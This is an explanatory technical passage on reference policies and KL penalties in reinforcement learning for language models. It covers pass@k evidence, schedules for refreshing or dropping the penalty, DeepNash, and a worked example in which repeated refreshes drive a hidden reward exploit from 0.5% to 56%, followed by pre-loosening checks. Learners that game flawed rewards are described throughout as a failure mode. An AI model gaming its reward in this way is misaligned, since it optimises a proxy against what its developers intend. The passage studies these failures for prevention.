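If reinforcement learning could only make existing abilities more reliable, a reference policy's blind spots would limit the learner even without a penalty for departing from that policy. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the premise using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. They compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The trained models did better at small k, but the starting models overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, pass@128 was about 9 percentage points higher for a starting model with 32 billion parameters than for its trained version.

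The researchers read the starting model's reasoning on 25 hard problems it had solved and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found a smaller effect of the same kind in a 14-billion-parameter model, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) explains how training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@10. Suppose 90 of 100 problems can be solved only with strategy A and the other ten only with strategy B. A model that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@10 of 99.9%. If training raises the use of A to 95%, pass@1 rises to 86% but pass@10 falls to 94%. Liu proves that when each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder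 for the model. The proof assumes that the model uses the same mixture of strategies on every problem. A model can avoid the loss if it learns to recognise which strategy a problem needs, or if one of its strategies is at least as good as the others on every problem.

*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) provides good evidence on the other side. It reports that reinforcement learning applied directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics, whereas applying it after fine-tuning on examples raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. The first result may not contradict Yue and colleagues, who also applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to pretrained models but tested them with more attempts.

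*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a behaviour that the starting model produced about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when only the complete behaviour earned a reward, but rewarding partial progress raised the behaviour's rate to nearly 50%. Whether this counts as a new ability depends partly on k, the number of attempts allowed. At a rate of 0.5%, the behaviour has a 27% chance of appearing at least once in 64 attempts and a 99% chance in 1,024. The same experiments provide stronger evidence of novelty, because the model combined partial steps into valid solutions that differed from its training examples.

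In practice, it matters whether the reference policy takes an action rarely or never. Reinforcement learning can make rare actions common if the reward provides enough guidance, but finding missing abilities can be extremely slow when only the final answer is rewarded. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that in the worst case any training method may need exponentially many reward checks to improve much on the starting model. Yue and colleagues found that training on a stronger model's answers added new patterns of reasoning, which suggests replacing a reference policy that lacks an ability instead of only loosening the anchoring to it. All the experiments described here used open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

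### Lowering, refreshing, dropping or replacing

When a reference policy becomes a hindrance, the simplest response is to lower β on a schedule. Adaptive blending weights make a similar adjustment from one situation to the next. Ackermann and colleagues tested a schedule on a one-billion-parameter model that learned to summarise online posts from a reward model's scores, with a larger reward model supplying the true reward. They kept the original reference policy and divided β by 2 in the second round of training, by 3 in the third, and so on. This did better than a fixed β.

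Refreshing the reference policy, or replacing it with a copy of the current learner at regular intervals, gave better results. The table shows the share of summaries that the larger reward model rated above the standard ones.

| | Pythia, 1 billion | Pythia, 2.8 billion | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
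| Fixed reference policy | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Refreshed reference policy | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

On a second task, general instruction following, refreshing the reference policy was no better overall than keeping it fixed, and was clearly worse for the largest model. Both comparisons used a separate judge to measure reward hacking, but neither tested for particular harms.

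In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) used refreshing to prolong the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, science, puzzles and instructions. They found that the penalty could come to dominate training, so they refreshed the reference policy when scores fell or stopped improving. When they extended the first run without a refresh, its score on programming contests dropped sharply. After a refresh with otherwise unchanged settings, scores continued to improve.

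By the end of training, average scores had risen by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. Each refresh also restarted the optimiser, which keeps track of recent updates, and later stages changed the data, the reward and the length of replies. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain came from refreshing the reference policy. At one stage the model began repeating answers without stopping, and the researchers had to penalise this. *Scaling Up RL* reports benchmark scores but no separate measure of harm.

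Some developers drop the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does this because models that learn long chains of reasoning move far from their starting point anyway. Its reward is a rule that checks the final answer. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 50% on a mathematics competition when trained with DAPO, compared with 30% when trained with a basic version of the algorithm. The score rose in steps as the developers added five other changes, but they did not test the effect of dropping the penalty on its own or measure harm.

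Even without the penalty, DAPO limits how far each update can move the model from its recent version. Under the usual limit, one update can raise a probability of 0.01 only to 0.012, and reaching 0.5 would take at least 22 updates. DAPO relaxes the limit so that 16 would be enough. The limit slows the drift but does not restrict how far the model can eventually go. NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for dropping the penalty applies mainly to models without earlier fine-tuning. Their model could already reason step by step, and they kept the penalty for stability, with a β of 0.0001.

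Dropping the penalty is much riskier when the learner can exploit flaws in the reward, as in Ackermann and colleagues' experiment where accuracy collapsed to 1.9%. They found that even when a reliable rule set the reward, training without a penalty came to favor easy problems at the expense of difficult ones. Accuracy on the hardest fifth of a mathematics test rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, then fell to 14.3%, while accuracy on the easiest fifth kept rising.

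Of these responses, only replacing the reference policy corrects its faults directly. Rudner and colleagues' Gaussian process is one example. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) gives another, from image generation. Developers normally use a technique called guidance to make images follow the prompt more closely. Anchoring to the model without guidance pulled the learner towards low-quality images, so the researchers anchored it to the guided version. They also weakened the penalty for departing from the reference when an image's reward was low and strengthened it when the reward was high, where exploits are more likely. This sped up training without reducing final performance.

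A reference policy can also improve alongside the learner. *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors* (Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner that looks several steps ahead as the reference policy for a simulated robot. The planner uses the learner's suggestions, so it improves as the learner does. But stored plans soon go out of date, so the researchers trained a separate network to imitate the planner and penalized the learner for deviating from that network. With a moderate penalty, the learner improved faster and performed better at the end of training than when it either ignored the planner or copied it.

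### When a moving reference policy removes the bias

DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego by playing against itself, shows what refreshing the reference can achieve when the reward is exact. Players cannot see the identity of their opponent's pieces, so a good strategy has to be partly random. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Ordinary self-play tends to circle around the equilibrium as each player adapts to the other.

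In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) use a KL-style penalty towards a reference policy to stop learning from circling. Learning then settles at a fixed point, but the reference policy biases it. They make that fixed point the next reference policy and repeat the process. This provably converges to an equilibrium of the original game, though the proof covers only simple two-player games.

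Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, and at equilibrium each player chooses heads half the time. The reference policy starts by choosing heads 99.9% of the time, and the penalty strength is 0.2. They give the result of the first round, and the results of the next two follow from the same equations.

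| | Matching player chooses heads | Other player chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Original reference policy | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| After round 1 | 89.6% | 26.3% |
| After round 2 | 47% | 39% |
| After round 3 | 48% | 50% |

If play had stopped after the first round, an opponent who always chose tails would have beaten the matching player in almost 90% of games. Two refreshes remove nearly all of this weakness, even though the original reference was almost completely wrong.

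DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online games against strong human players, reaching third place in the platform's rankings, and won more than 97% of its games against earlier programs. The trained network still gave small probabilities to obvious mistakes, so the researchers added a step that removes very unlikely moves. Stratego's rules define winning exactly, so the proxy reward is the same as the true reward, and removing the reference policy's influence leaves the agent optimizing only what the designers want.

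### The hidden cost of refreshing

When the reward is flawed, the same process removes the protection that the reference policy provides. Suppose each round of training reaches the best penalised policy, which then becomes the next reference policy. After two rounds,

π₂ ∝ π₁·exp(r/β) ∝ π₀·exp(r/β)·exp(r/β) = π₀·exp(2r/β)

and after n rounds,

πₙ ∝ π₀·exp(n·r/β) = π₀·exp(r/(β/n))

This is the best policy under a single penalty of strength β/n towards the original reference policy, as Ackermann and colleagues also derive. In the three-reply example, five refreshes at β = 1 therefore produce the same harmful policy as a single run at β = 0.2.

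| Refreshes at β = 1 | KL from the latest reference policy | KL from the original | Exploit | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5% | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 2.6% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 10.0% | −0.43 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 2.19 | 28.7% | −2.31 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 3.89 | 56.2% | −5.24 |

No single round moves the policy by more than 0.19 nats, and the five steps add up to only 0.64 nats, about a sixth of the true distance from the original, so an engineer who monitored only the penalty would see nothing alarming.

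If β changes between rounds, the reciprocals add up, so the rounds are equivalent to a single penalty of strength 1/(1/β₁ + 1/β₂ + …). Doubling β at every refresh therefore keeps that strength above half of the first β, no matter how many refreshes follow. That may still be too weak, as it is in this example.

Real training can go better than the formula suggests. Ackermann and colleagues compared training with a fixed β of 0.06 to training with a β of 0.3 and a regularly refreshed reference, which should be equivalent after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by then, but the true reward was considerably higher with refreshing. They attribute this to the long rounds, which gave the learner time to move away from narrow peaks in the reward, where exploits tend to lie. This result is encouraging for average quality, but a rare and serious harm could become more common without lowering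 the average much.

### What to measure before each loosening

An engineer should keep a frozen copy of the original reference policy throughout training, including after a refresh or replacement. Before each loosening, the current learner should meet three conditions:

1. Its true reward on a fresh sample is higher than the original's and has not fallen since the last loosening.
2. On the same test situations as the original, its rate of each known harm is below a ceiling that the designers set before training, even at the upper end of the confidence interval.
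3. Its total KL divergence from the original, added up over whole runs, is within a range where the designers have already checked behaviour directly. If it is not, they should look for new kinds of harm before continuing.

In the three-reply example, suppose the ceiling for the exploit is 1% and the engineer checks 2,000 replies after each round. The first round would typically produce about 11 exploits, which puts the upper 95% limit at 0.9%, so training could continue. The second round would produce about 51, and the true reward would have fallen below the original policy's. The engineer should then return to the policy from the first round and repair the reward before loosening anything further.
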